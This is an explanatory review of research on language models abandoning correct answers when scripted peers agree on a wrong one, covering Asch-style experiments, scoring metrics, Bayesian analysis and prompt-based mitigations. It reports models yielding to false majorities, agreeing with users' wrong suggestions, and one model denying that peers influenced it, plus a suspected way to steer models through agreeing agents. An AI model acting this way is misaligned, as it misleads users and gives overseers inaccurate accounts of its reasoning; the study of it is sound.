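# Prompting and training interventions that reduce language model conformity to false majorities

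## The false-majority experiment and how its results are measured

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It conforms when it shifts its answer toward the one a group has given. Companies increasingly run several models together as agents that read, check and extend one another's output. In these groups, a model that can solve a problem alone may drop its correct solution once several peers agree on a wrong one, and one agent's error can then spread to the others. Researchers have tried to reduce this switching with new instructions and further training. Nearly all of that work uses one experimental design, which comes from 1950s social psychology.

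### Asch's line experiment

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which college students, in groups of seven to nine, each said aloud which of three lines was the same length as another line. Only one student in each group was a real subject. The others worked for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line. People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 subjects sided with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their choices on those 12 rounds, although about a quarter of them never did.

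Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but larger groups raised the error rate little further. A single truthful partner cut errors to about a quarter of their usual level. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, replicated the basic result at the University of Bern, with an error rate of 33%, or 25% when correct answers earned money.

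Much of the conformity in Asch's experiments came from a wish to save face. *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response* (Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald, 2013) discusses a later Asch experiment in which errors fell from 36.7% to 12.5% when subjects could answer in private. A language model has no audience to be embarrassed in front of, so the parallel with people is loose, but the same procedure can be used to test it.

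### The version for language models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, set out one of the first full versions. The model first answers a question alone, and the experimenter records the answer. The experimenter then writes the answers of several invented participants into the prompt (the text that the model receives as input), all of them naming the same wrong option. Finally the model answers the question again, as the last participant in line. A prompt for this final step might look as follows:

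> Which of these planets has the shortest day?
> (A) Earth (B) Jupiter (C) Mars (D) Venus
> Four other assistants have already replied. The first picked D, the second picked D, the third picked D and the fourth picked D.
> Reply with one letter.

The correct answer is B, since Jupiter turns once in about ten hours. The first step uses the same prompt without the third line. Replacing every D with B tests whether the model will follow peers who are right. The second step's prompt normally leaves out the model's own first answer, so a "switch" is a difference between two separate runs rather than a change of mind within one conversation.

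*Scripted peers* are peers whose answers the experimenter writes, without any other model taking part. A *false majority* is a group of peers in which most or all give the same wrong answer. Scripting lets the experimenter hold everything constant except what the peers claim, but it is less realistic than using live models, which argue, give reasons and reply to objections.

Extra text in a prompt can distract a model whatever it contains, so Zhu and colleagues also ran a control in which the peers' answers were scattered over different options. Adding more of these peers barely changed the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Unanimous peers lowered it considerably, so the drop came from their agreement rather than from the extra text.

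### Scoring the answers

In an invented example, a model working alone answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. The experimenter then asks those 70 questions again with a false majority in the prompt, meaning peers who agree on a wrong answer, and the model still answers 52 correctly. *Resistance* is the share of initially correct answers that the model keeps when shown a false majority, here 52 out of 70, or 74%. The other 18 are *harmful revisions*, changes from a correct to a wrong answer after the peers' answers are added to the prompt.

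The model also retries the other 30 questions, which it got wrong alone, this time with peers who agree on the right answer. It corrects 18 of them. These corrections are called *beneficial revisions*, and *receptivity* is the share of initially wrong answers corrected this way, which here is 18 out of 30, or 60%.

The *conformity rate* is the share of initially correct answers on which the model switches under a false majority, but papers differ on which switches they count. Suppose that 16 of the 18 lost answers went to the peers' answer and two went to some other wrong option. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, count every wrong answer, which would give 18 out of 70, or 26%. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, and Zhu and colleagues count only switches to the peers' answer, which would give 16 out of 70, or 23%. The narrow count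 is better evidence that the model followed the group, while the broad count includes all the accuracy lost because of the group. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, use the narrow count and report the remainder separately. Third answers and refusals to answer made up 2% to 9% of their cases, so their resistance and conformity figures add up to slightly less than 100%.

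Weng and colleagues also report a "conformity rate" for when peers are right, which others call receptivity. This difference in wording can mislead more seriously than the first, because their results table marks a lower value as better, even though they grant in the text that learning from a correct group could be useful.

A *one-sided* test scores a method only when the peers are wrong, while a *two-sided* test also scores it when they are right. Suppose a new instruction raises the number of surviving answers in the example from 52 to 58 and lowers the number of corrected ones from 18 to 13. A one-sided test would show only that resistance rose from 74% to 83%. A two-sided test would show that the instruction saved six correct answers but also prevented five corrections. Whether the instruction helps overall depends on how often the peers are right, and if they usually are, following them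 can be reasonable.

### Independence and anticonformity

High resistance can come from good judgment or from obstinacy, and psychologists described a similar distinction in the 1960s. Willis and Hollander (1963) tested the core of it in *An Experimental Study of Three Response Modes in Social Influence Situations*, and Richard Willis set out the terms in a 1965 article. An independent person may consider the group's view but gives it no weight in the decision, while an anticonforming person does the opposite of what the group wants. Nail and colleagues stress that conformity and anticonformity are both forms of dependence, because in both the group's position determines the response.

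Willis and Hollander had 36 students judge whether lines were longer or shorter than a stated length. Each student then received a partner's supposed judgment and judged again. The partner's answers followed a script that agreed with the student's first judgment exactly half the time. The design depends on the trials where the partner agrees, because only these distinguish independent students from anticonforming ones. Both keep their first answer when the partner disagrees, but only the anticonforming student changes it when the partner agrees.

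The experimenters scored net conformity as the share of disagreements in which a student switched to the partner's answer, minus the share of agreements in which the student switched away from it. Students who believed their partner was excellent averaged 0.54. Those who believed their partner was nearly always wrong averaged −0.14, meaning they switched away from the partner's answer at a higher rate than they switched to it.

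Hussain and Nielbo borrow Willis's terms but change their meaning. They use *independence* for judging each peer claim on its merits and *anticonformity* for keeping an answer whatever the peers say. Under Willis's definition, a model that never changes its answer would count as independent because it gives the group no weight. The newer usage suits mitigation research better, because developers want a model that can tell good peer answers from bad ones, and a model that ignores its peers is the most likely to be mistaken for one. The table shows how four idealized models would behave.

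| Type of model | Right alone, peers wrong | Wrong alone, peers right | Right alone, peers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every majority | Switches to the wrong answer | Corrects its answer | Keeps its answer |
| Never moves (anticonformity in the newer sense) | Keeps its answer | Stays wrong | Keeps its answer |
| Opposes every majority (anticonformity in Willis's sense) | Keeps its answer | Stays wrong | Switches to a wrong answer |
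| Judges each claim on its merits (independence in the newer sense) | Usually keeps its answer | Usually corrects its answer | Keeps its answer |

A one-sided test yields only the first column of results, where the last three models look almost the same.

Real models can do well in that column and fail in other conditions. When Weng and colleagues confronted Llama 3.1 70B with a plain false majority, it lost only 9.2% of its correct answers. In another condition, the peers gave wrong answers for several rounds and then the right answer in the last one. The model lost 73.5% of the answers it had got right alone, even though the peers now agreed with them. Willis called this pattern anticonformity. Part of the loss may instead be confusion caused by the long record of wrong answers in the prompt, which could occur without any opposition to the group. Whatever the cause, a test with a single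 round of wrong peers would have missed the weakness.

### Where an intervention acts

Developers can change a model's input or the model itself. The simplest tool is the *system prompt*, a fixed text that the developer places before the user's question, which might tell the model to act as an independent expert. Developers can also put an instruction next to the question. Neither method changes the model, so the effect lasts only while the text is in the input.

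*Fine-tuning* continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model's answers resemble the examples. The change persists without any special instruction. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. Both methods share the problem of the one-sided test, because if the peers are wrong in every training question, a model can score perfectly by ignoring them altogether.

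### Current models still conform

Newer models still conform to false majorities. Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, on nine tasks that included a text version of Asch's lines. When seven peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models gave it too in 13.3% of cases on average. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached 40.8%, and none of the others exceeded 16.9%. Rates are higher on harder material. Across 23 open-weight models, Hussain and Nielbo measured 22.8% on a broad multiple-choice exam and 71.0% on short factual questions.

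Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on the leading commercial models in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, based on tests run in October 2026. Earlier studies had asked many questions once, but they asked the same question many times because a model's answers vary by chance. If a model picks the right option on 80% of its attempts, it will follow a right answer with a wrong one a fifth of the time even without peers, and a study with only two trials may record this as conformity. With a hundred answers from before peers are introduced and a hundred from after, researchers can compare the two distributions directly.

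The six models were GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. Each filled the blank in ten English sentences 100 times, which showed which words it favored. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou then built multiple-choice questions around pairs of words. Some pairs contained two words that the model had written in at least 5% of its attempts. Others contained its most frequent word and a word it had never written, which was close, somewhat similar or distant in meaning.

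The model answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times after each group of 1, 2, 5 or 10 invented participants had endorsed an answer. The participants always endorsed whichever word of the pair the model had chosen less often alone. The *conformity shift* is the change in the share of answers that go to that word.

When both words came from the model's own repertoire, the average shift was 22 percentage points with one participant and 49 points with ten. For words the model had never written, ten participants produced a shift of 30 points when the meanings were near, 24 when they were somewhat similar and zero when they were distant. The averages barely changed between five participants and ten, just as enlarging the majority soon stopped having much effect on Asch's students. With ten participants and two favored words, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for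 Gemini 3.8 Flash.

One sentence described hikers looking forward to a certain kind of view from a summit. When GPT-6 Sol chose alone between "breathtaking" and "spectacular", it never picked "spectacular" in 100 attempts. It picked the word 9 times after one participant had endorsed it, 99 times after two and 100 times after five. It never picked "obstructed", however many participants endorsed it. Models rarely moved away from a word that participants endorsed, but for a sentence about a gallery with few visitors, one model's choice of "deserted" over "empty" fell from 43% to 2% after five participants recommended "deserted".

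These questions have no single correct answer, since "spectacular" is as good a word as "breathtaking". The shifts are therefore neither harmful nor beneficial revisions, and the study cannot measure lost accuracy. It does show that a few lines of scripted agreement can overturn a leading model's stable preference, provided the alternative is plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suspect that someone could exploit this by leading a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents, but they did not test this.

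## When a model should follow the majority

Agreement among peers is evidence, and it is sometimes strong enough that a model should drop an answer it was fairly sure of. If a model has figures for its own reliability and that of its peers, probability theory gives exactly when it should switch to the majority's answer. Real models rarely have either figure, but the calculation shows which factors a good intervention would need to make them respond to.

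### What agreement is worth

Suppose a question has two options, A and B. A model favors A with confidence p, and n peers, each right with probability r, all name B. The odds on A are the probability that A is right divided by the probability that B is right, or p / (1 − p). Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if A is right divided by its probability if B is right.

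If A is right, a peer who names B has made a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − r. If B is right, the peer names it with probability r. Each peer therefore multiplies the odds by (1 − r) / r, and n peers who err independently do so n times:

> odds on A afterwards = p / (1 − p) × ((1 − r) / r)ⁿ

If a model is 80% confident in answer A and four peers who are each right 70% of the time disagree with it, the odds that A is right start at 4 to 1, and each peer multiplies them by 3/7. The chance that A is right falls to 63% after one peer, 42% after two, 24% after three and 12% after four. To be right as often as possible, the model should switch once this chance falls below half, which here happens after the second peer.

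If the four peers are instead copies of one model and always give the same answer, the other three add no evidence once the first has named B. The factor of 3/7 applies only once, so the chance that A is right stays at 63% and the model should keep its answer. But the prompt may be identical in both cases, listing four assistants who all picked B.

A model that cannot tell whether its peers are copies or independent can average over the two cases. Copies always agree, whereas four independent peers of this quality agree only about a quarter of the time, so unanimity makes copying more likely. If the model initially considers the two cases equally likely, its own answer has a 57% chance of being correct. It should keep that answer as long as its initial estimate of the chance of copying was above roughly 29%.

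### Peers that share their mistakes

When a question has more than two options, independent peers who get it wrong should often pick different wrong answers, which would make agreement on one answer even stronger evidence. But language models often pick the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

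Mixing models from different companies does not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzed results from the HELM collection of benchmarks and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Sharing a developer added only about two percentage points, and more accurate models agreed on their errors more often. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes a test by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families, acting as judges, supplied about as much information as two independent votes. In the example above, two independent votes would leave the model's own answer at 42%, while nine would lower it to about 0.2%. Counting models can therefore greatly overstate the evidence for the majority's answer, though the ratio of nine to two applies only to the models and tasks in that test.

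Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) likewise argue about people, in *Epistemic Vigilance*, that a widely shared idea deserves extra credence only if those who hold it reached it independently. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. It also found that a source's errors are most dangerous when they match a wrong answer the receiving model already finds plausible. Models with similar training can easily supply such answers.

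Models have more obvious trouble with the reliability of peers, r in the formula. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt for a four-option question included a prediction and stated how often the predictor was right. The prediction should have no effect if the predictor is right 25% of the time, which is chance, and should rule out the predicted option if the predictor is never right. Both models tested, a Gemma and a Qwen, still moved substantially toward the predicted option in each case, and they moved further at a stated reliability of 1% than at 5%.

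### Information and social pressure

The formula treats peers only as evidence, but people also go along with a group to win approval or avoid ridicule. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) introduced the terms that researchers still use for these two kinds of influence: *informational influence*, which is accepting what others report as evidence about reality, and *normative influence*, which is conforming to what others expect.

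Deutsch and Gerard (1955) repeated Asch's line-judgment task with students at New York University. On 24 trials, the majority gave a wrong answer. Students who sat with the group and answered aloud agreed with the wrong answer 7.1 times on average, while students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons agreed 5.9 times. When the experimenters promised theater tickets to the most accurate groups, students behind partitions agreed 12.5 times, even though each error hurt their group's chances of winning.

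Deutsch and Gerard concluded that normative pressure could not account for all the errors students made behind the partitions. They compared these students to a person who judges two lines by eye and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument disagrees. That person may well change their mind, and hardly anyone would attribute the change to social pressure. The partitions did not remove all social pressure, however, because many students did not realize their answers were anonymous.

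Much of the conformity in language models looks informational. Soffer and colleagues found that each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, where peers should count most under the formula. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tries to separate the two influences by comparing models with the Bayesian ideal. Nine models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, played a doctor, a defense lawyer and an investment analyst. Each case had two equally likely answers. The model received one clue of its own and the verdicts of one to three human or AI advisors, and the prompt stated how accurate the clue and the verdicts were.

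Because the accuracy is known, Bayes' rule determines how much weight each item should get. The researchers estimated the weight each item actually got, on a scale where 1 is the Bayesian amount. The last column of the table shows the accuracy a Bayesian would have to assume to give the advisors their estimated weight.

| Scenario | Stated accuracy | Weight of own clue | Weight of each advisor | Accuracy implied by advisor's weight |
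|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |
| Medical | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |

Models nearly always chose the likelier option, and their confidence rose with the strength of the evidence, as informational influence predicts. They gave human and AI advisors equal weight. In the legal cases, where every source was weak, the models gave advisors more weight than they deserved. When the models' own clue and the advisors' verdicts cancelled out, they sided with their clue 40% of the time, compared with 54% in the medical cases and 61% in the investment cases. The researchers call this overweighting "normative-like" and propose that high uncertainty makes models rely less on weighing evidence and more on the crowd.

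The design does not support so strong a conclusion. The prompts never varied social pressure, and each level of accuracy came with a different profession, so the legal setting itself may have produced the result. The excess is also small, equivalent to treating an advisor who is 55% accurate as 58% accurate. Models that adjust only partway to a stated accuracy would overrate weak advisors and underrate strong ones even without a social motive. That would not explain why, in the legal cases, the models trusted an advisor more than an equally accurate clue of their own.

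In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether a meeting room should display a banana or an apple, a question with no right answer. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that the other participants preferred the other. Four of the models followed their peers more often when told the ballot was named than when told it was secret. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot but conformed much more when also told that the vote would count in its performance review. Telling the models that their peers had inspected the room, an informational cue, also raised conformity in five of the six.

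This is better evidence that social cues matter in their own right. A model that has learned how office workers tend to vote could produce the same results, however, so they do not show that a model wants approval. Some conformity may depend on incidental wording about names, reviews and teammates, which developers could remove.

### Is yielding a mistake?

If peers are evidence, many of the "errors" in a false-majority test are defensible. The prompt usually doesn't indicate how reliable the peers are or whether they worked independently. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that one of Asch's subjects, with his eyes closed, might "safely risk his life" on the group's unanimous judgment. In the example above, a model that faces four independent peers who are each right 70% of the time should switch, and switching would be correct in 88% of such cases, but a one-sided test counts every switch as a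 failure.

Hussain and Nielbo point out that a confident wrong peer and a confident right peer look identical inside the exchange. This objection holds for any single switch, but it does not excuse a model that yields to wrong peers as readily as to right ones, because the model's own knowledge differs from question to question. If the peers are all copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, a model that is 95% sure of its answer should keep it, while one that is only 55% sure should switch. A model whose confidence tracks its accuracy will therefore yield more often when it is wrong, even though the peers' messages look the same.

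Distrusting everyone equally would lose this advantage. Sperber and colleagues note that people gain immensely from what others tell them, but that no failsafe method filters out all the misinformation without also discarding some accurate information. They argue that people therefore rely on *epistemic vigilance*, a set of mental mechanisms for judging what others say. Vigilance is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. Pedestrians on a crowded street, for example, trust one another not to collide but still watch for careless walkers.

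Vigilance can concern the source (whether the speaker is competent and honest) or the content (whether the claim fits what the listener already knows). Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before. A listener who discounted every speaker equally would reject true reports along with false ones, and Hussain and Nielbo apply this argument to models instructed to stand firm. Scripted peers usually have no track record and give no reasons, so the model has little besides its own knowledge of the subject with which to judge their claims.

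### Threshold and discrimination

An intervention can make a model more reluctant to yield, or it can make the model better at telling when to yield. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures the two effects separately. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, set out the standard formulas in a study of when models should act. A *hit* is a response that the situation called for, and a *false alarm* is the same response when it did not. Applied to peers, a hit is a switch to a right majority and a false alarm is a switch to a wrong one. With H and F as the rates of each, and z as the function that converts a rate into a position on the bell curve:

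> discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> threshold: c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means that the model separates the two situations better. A higher c means that it needs more persuading before it yields.

The table shows both measures for the hypothetical model from the previous section, before and after the instruction that made it yield less often. The last row shows a hypothetical intervention that improves the model's judgment.

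| | Yields to wrong peers | Yields to right peers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 26% | 60% | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Instruction to stand firm | 17% | 43% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Better judgment | 17% | 70% | 1.47 | 0.21 |

The two interventions would score the same on a one-sided test. The instruction mainly raised the threshold, whereas better judgment reduced both kinds of error and barely changed the threshold.

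A higher threshold can still be useful. The instruction prevents about 9 errors in every 100 encounters with wrong peers, but it also prevents about 17 corrections in every 100 encounters with right ones. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if the peers are wrong in about two-thirds or more of the disagreements in which one side is right. A developer who expects hostile or very weak peers might use it, but most developers would not build a group of models that are wrong so often.

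Research on other decisions suggests that instructions mostly change a model's threshold for giving a response, with less effect on its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell cases apart. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how well 13 models refused unsafe requests and answered safe ones under a range of system prompts. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. Differences in discrimination were smaller and varied in direction across models, and clearer instructions increased refusals without reliably improving discrimination. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for manipulations meant to bias a model's judgments. In the 14 comparisons where responses had room to move in every condition, the threshold shifted reliably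 in all 14 and discrimination in only three.

Neither study involved peers, so we can only predict from them that telling a model to resist the group will also make it reject some good corrections. Along the trade-off line that Hussain and Nielbo measured, methods gain resistance only by losing receptivity, which is roughly what a moving threshold would produce. Training may be able to improve discrimination as well. When Dong and colleagues added a fixed signal to models' internal activity, the models' readiness to act shifted, with no significant change in discrimination. Training models on correct answers about when to act improved discrimination, although it also moved the threshold.

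## The first prompt experiments: dissenters, summaries, personas and double-checking

Two research groups proposed the first four remedies for conformity in language models, and all four change only the prompt. Zhu and colleagues (ACL, July 2025) altered the peer answers shown to the model. Weng and colleagues (ICLR, 2025) kept the peer answers the same and gave the model new instructions. Neither group tested whether its methods do harm when the peers are right, as Hussain and Nielbo point out in their later retest on 23 models.

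The table shows each method applied to the earlier question about the planet with the shortest day, where the correct answer is B and four assistants have all picked D.

| Method | Proposed by | Change to the prompt | In the planet question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | Zhu and colleagues | Adds a peer who names a different wrong answer | A fifth assistant picks C |
| Question Distillation | Zhu and colleagues | Replaces the list of peer answers with one sentence | "All the assistants before you picked D" |
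| Empowered Persona | Weng and colleagues | Replaces the system prompt | The model reads that it is an independent thinker |
| Reflection | Weng and colleagues | Adds a second message after the model has answered | The model reads a request to re-evaluate its answer |

### A dissenter who is also wrong

In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis argued that a group is less prone to conformity if it appoints a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to object. Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which an extra participant names a different wrong option from the majority's without giving an argument. If the model then answers correctly, it cannot have copied the answer from this dissenter.

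The experiments used four small models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each came in a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, further trained to follow requests. The main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, which the models took alongside up to nine scripted peers.

Devil's Advocate clearly raised resistance in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, the models that conformed most. It did less for Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little without it. Zhu and colleagues published these results as charts without exact figures, so the effect sizes are known only roughly. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the method worked about as well on a survey of opinions as on the exam. In people, however, Vernon Allen and John Levine found in 1969 that extra dissent reduced conformity less on matters of opinion than on matters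 of fact.

A second wrong answer could help because it gives the model a good reason to trust the group less. When two peers disagree, at least one of them must be mistaken. But the same reasoning applies when the majority is right and the dissenter is wrong, and the model would then keep a wrong answer that the majority could have corrected. Zhu and colleagues could not measure this, because their factual tests used only questions that the model had answered correctly alone.

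The method is also hard to use outside an experiment, because whoever scripts the dissenter has to know the correct answer to make sure the dissenter doesn't give it. A developer who doesn't know the correct answer could pick the dissenter's answer at random from the options the majority didn't choose. On a four-option question, this dissenter would give the correct answer a third of the time when the majority is wrong, and never when the majority is right.

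Zhu and colleagues also tried Devil's Advocate against *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whatever its user believes. They took trivia questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The base model gave a sycophantic answer 63.2% of the time, and the instruction-tuned model 25.2%. Adding a second wrong suggestion lowered these rates to 41.4% and 12.4%.

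In one example, the user asked for the Latin term meaning "word for word" and said they trusted it must be "Literalis", and the model agreed. When the user instead suggested "Literalis or Fidelis", the model rejected both and answered "verbatim".

In this version, a single user names two candidates, and there is no dissenter. Naming two makes the user sound less certain, which could by itself explain why the model agreed less often. It is also unclear from the description of the procedure whether the model retried every question or only those on which it had given in. If it retried only those, the second suggestion could correct wrong answers but not spoil right ones, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

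### A summary in place of a list

Despite its name, Question Distillation shortens the peers' answers and leaves the question unchanged. The idea came from examining the internals of Llama 3 8B. As a model produces each word, its *attention* mechanism assigns each earlier part of the text a weight that determines how much that part contributes to the next step of the computation.

Zhu and colleagues mapped the weights for an exam question about neural networks, after several participants had wrongly chosen B. The weights were concentrated on the repeated Bs, and the model answered B. They then replaced the list of answers with a single line from the experiment's organizer saying that all earlier participants had chosen B. The majority's choice received less weight, and the model correctly answered C. Summaries of this kind substantially reduced conformity across the whole exam.

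The summary contains nearly the same evidence as the list, because the prompt already gives the number of participants. A model that treated its peers' answers purely as evidence should respond to both in the same way. The difference suggests that some conformity comes from how the answers are formatted, which developers can easily change.

Repetition may be the important part of the format, as Zhu and colleagues believe, but their comparison does not isolate its effect, because the summary also shortens the prompt and replaces the participants' own statements with a report by the organizer. A prompt in which the organizer reported each participant's choice on a separate line would help to distinguish these explanations.

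The attention maps add little support for the explanation. They cover a single question, and the model will almost inevitably give B less total attention when the prompt mentions it fewer times, whether or not those attention weights determine the answer. A causal test would reduce the attention paid to the repeated answers, without changing the text, and check whether the model's answer changed. It would also help to map attention on questions where the model resisted the majority. If attention was just as concentrated on the repeated answer there, that would be evidence against the explanation.

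Zhu and colleagues measured the probability each model gave its chosen option before any peers appeared. This probability was higher on questions where the model never conformed than on questions where it conformed at least once. So even without mitigation, the models tended to conform where they were less confident. Neither method's results show whether it preserved this pattern, mainly protecting answers the model had good reason to keep, or made the model less likely to change any answer.

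### The five conditions of BenchForm

Weng and colleagues tested their methods on BenchForm, a benchmark they built from 3,299 multiple-choice questions. Its 13 tasks include working out who holds which gift after a series of swaps and picking the sarcastic sentence from a pair. Six scripted peers answer before the model does.

Weng and colleagues asked each question under five conditions, which they call protocols. The table describes each protocol and gives the accuracy of three of the 12 models they tested.

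| Protocol | Earlier rounds | Peers on the current question | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | No peers | 65.6% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Correct Guidance | None | All right | 70.1% | 85.2% | 45.4% |
| Wrong Guidance | None | All wrong | 63.4% | 51.6% | 73.7% |
| Trust | Peers right five times | All wrong | 40.1% | 52.9% | 70.5% |
| Doubt | Peers wrong five times | All right | 20.8% | 53.3% | 17.7% |

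Weng and colleagues added the earlier rounds to see whether a model would come to trust or doubt its peers. The model reads a written history of five questions with everyone's answers, including five attributed to the model itself, though it never took part in these rounds. The history doesn't show which answers were right.

The answers attributed to the model are always correct, so the model appears to agree with its peers in all five earlier rounds of Trust and to disagree with them in all five of Doubt. Language models readily continue patterns in their input, so a model could follow the peers in Trust and oppose them in Doubt without estimating how reliable they are. Most of the effect appeared after a single earlier round. Llama 3 70B lost 62.3% of its correct answers under Doubt after one round and 69.9% after five.

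Following the peers in Trust is also easy to defend. Five right answers out of five suggest a reliability of about 86% under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a rate from a short record. That is higher than Qwen2 72B's accuracy alone, which is 69.1%. If the model recognized that the peers had been right and treated the six as a single source, it should switch to their answer on any two-option question where it was less than 86% sure of its own. BenchForm would still count each of these switches as a failure.

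Weng and colleagues introduced the *independence rate*, the share of initially correct answers that a model still gets right under both Trust and Doubt. A model scores poorly if it always follows its peers, because of Trust, or always opposes them, because of Doubt. GPT-3.5 scored 6.1%, GPT-4o 55.4% and Qwen2 72B, the best of the 12 models, 57.6%.

The measure leaves out every question that the model got wrong alone, so a model that never changed an answer would score 100%.

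BenchForm also provides evidence that a dissenter can increase conformity. When one of the six peers in Trust dissented and gave the right answer, Qwen2 72B's conformity rate rose from about 30% to 39.9%, and Llama 3.1 405B's rose from 15.3% to 29.7%. But this dissenter had been wrong in all the earlier rounds, so the models had some reason to discount its answer. When the six peers split evenly, GPT-4o's rate fell from 37.9% to 17.3%. Whether a dissenter helps seems to depend on its record and on how many others join it.

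### Personas and double-checking

The default system prompt in BenchForm describes the model only as a helpful assistant. For Empowered Persona, Weng and colleagues wrote three replacements, including one with the instruction to "resist the pressure to conform". They kept a milder one, which describes "a thoughtful and independent thinker" who checks other people's answers against its own knowledge while "being open to agreeing with others when their answers are correct".

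Weng and colleagues got the idea for Reflection by asking Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B to explain their choices in 514 cases where they had conformed. Llama 3 70B admitted the influence of its peers and changed its answer in 129 of 254 cases. Qwen2 72B denied any influence and kept its answer in 222 of 260, even though its result had changed on every question once peers were present. Explanations like these are poor evidence of what produced an answer. But in the rare cases where Qwen2 72B corrected itself, it attributed the correction to its own reflection, and Weng and colleagues based the method on this.

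With Reflection, the model answers in the presence of its peers and then receives a second message. The version Weng and colleagues kept begins "Please re-evaluate your previous answer based on your own knowledge". It lets the model agree with others if their reasoning is sound but tells it to "prioritize your independent judgment".

The table shows the independence rates, including the results for three further models that Weng and colleagues report in an appendix.

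| Model | Default | Empowered Persona | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 28.6% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.6% | 68.6% | Little change |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 74.6% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.1% | 64.5% | Higher |
| GLM-4-Plus | 51.0% | 70.9% | 73.5% |

The persona improved the independence rate of all five models by between 8 and 20 points. Reflection produced the largest gains but was less predictable. It cut GPT-4o's conformity rate under Trust from 37.9% to 11.0% but raised Qwen2 72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%. Weng and colleagues explain that Qwen2 72B tended to abandon its original answer for the majority's when it reflected. A request to re-evaluate an answer can suggest that the answer was wrong, and the answer six peers agree on is then the obvious alternative.

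The table's 68.5% independence rate for Llama 3 70B is inconsistent with the other published figures. Weng and colleagues report that with Reflection this model still lost 35.2% of its correct answers under Doubt, so at most 64.8% can have survived both Doubt and Trust. The improvement is large either way, with the conformity rate falling from 69.9% to 35.2% under Doubt and from 44.4% to 22.8% under Trust.

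Two features of the experiment make all these gains harder to interpret. Weng and colleagues reported results on the same questions they used to compare the candidate prompts, which favors wording that happens to suit those questions. Reflection also gives the model a second attempt, which might improve some answers even without peers. To separate this effect from resistance to peers, Weng and colleagues would need to ask the model to double-check answers it had given alone, but they report only conformity and independence rates for Reflection.

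### What happened when the peers were right

BenchForm's Correct Guidance protocol measures how often a model corrects a wrong answer when its peers give the right one. In Llama 3.1 405B, the persona reduced this rate from 29.0% to 13.2%. Weng and colleagues cite the drop as a sign that the method works, but it is a drawback, because the model accepted fewer valid corrections.

Working alone, this model got about 26 of every 100 questions wrong. When its peers were right, it corrected between seven and eight of these by default but only between three and four with the persona, a loss of about four correct answers per 100 questions. By default, a plain false majority made the model lose only about seven correct answers per 100 questions, so no remedy could have saved more than that. The persona also made Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B less likely to accept correct answers from peers, although it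 included an explicit instruction to stay open to them.

Reflection had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1 405B in the single-round tests. After double-checking, the model followed its peers more often, whether they were right or wrong. A lower threshold for yielding would explain this, just as a higher one would explain the persona's effect on corrections. Neither result suggests that the model got better at telling right peers from wrong ones.

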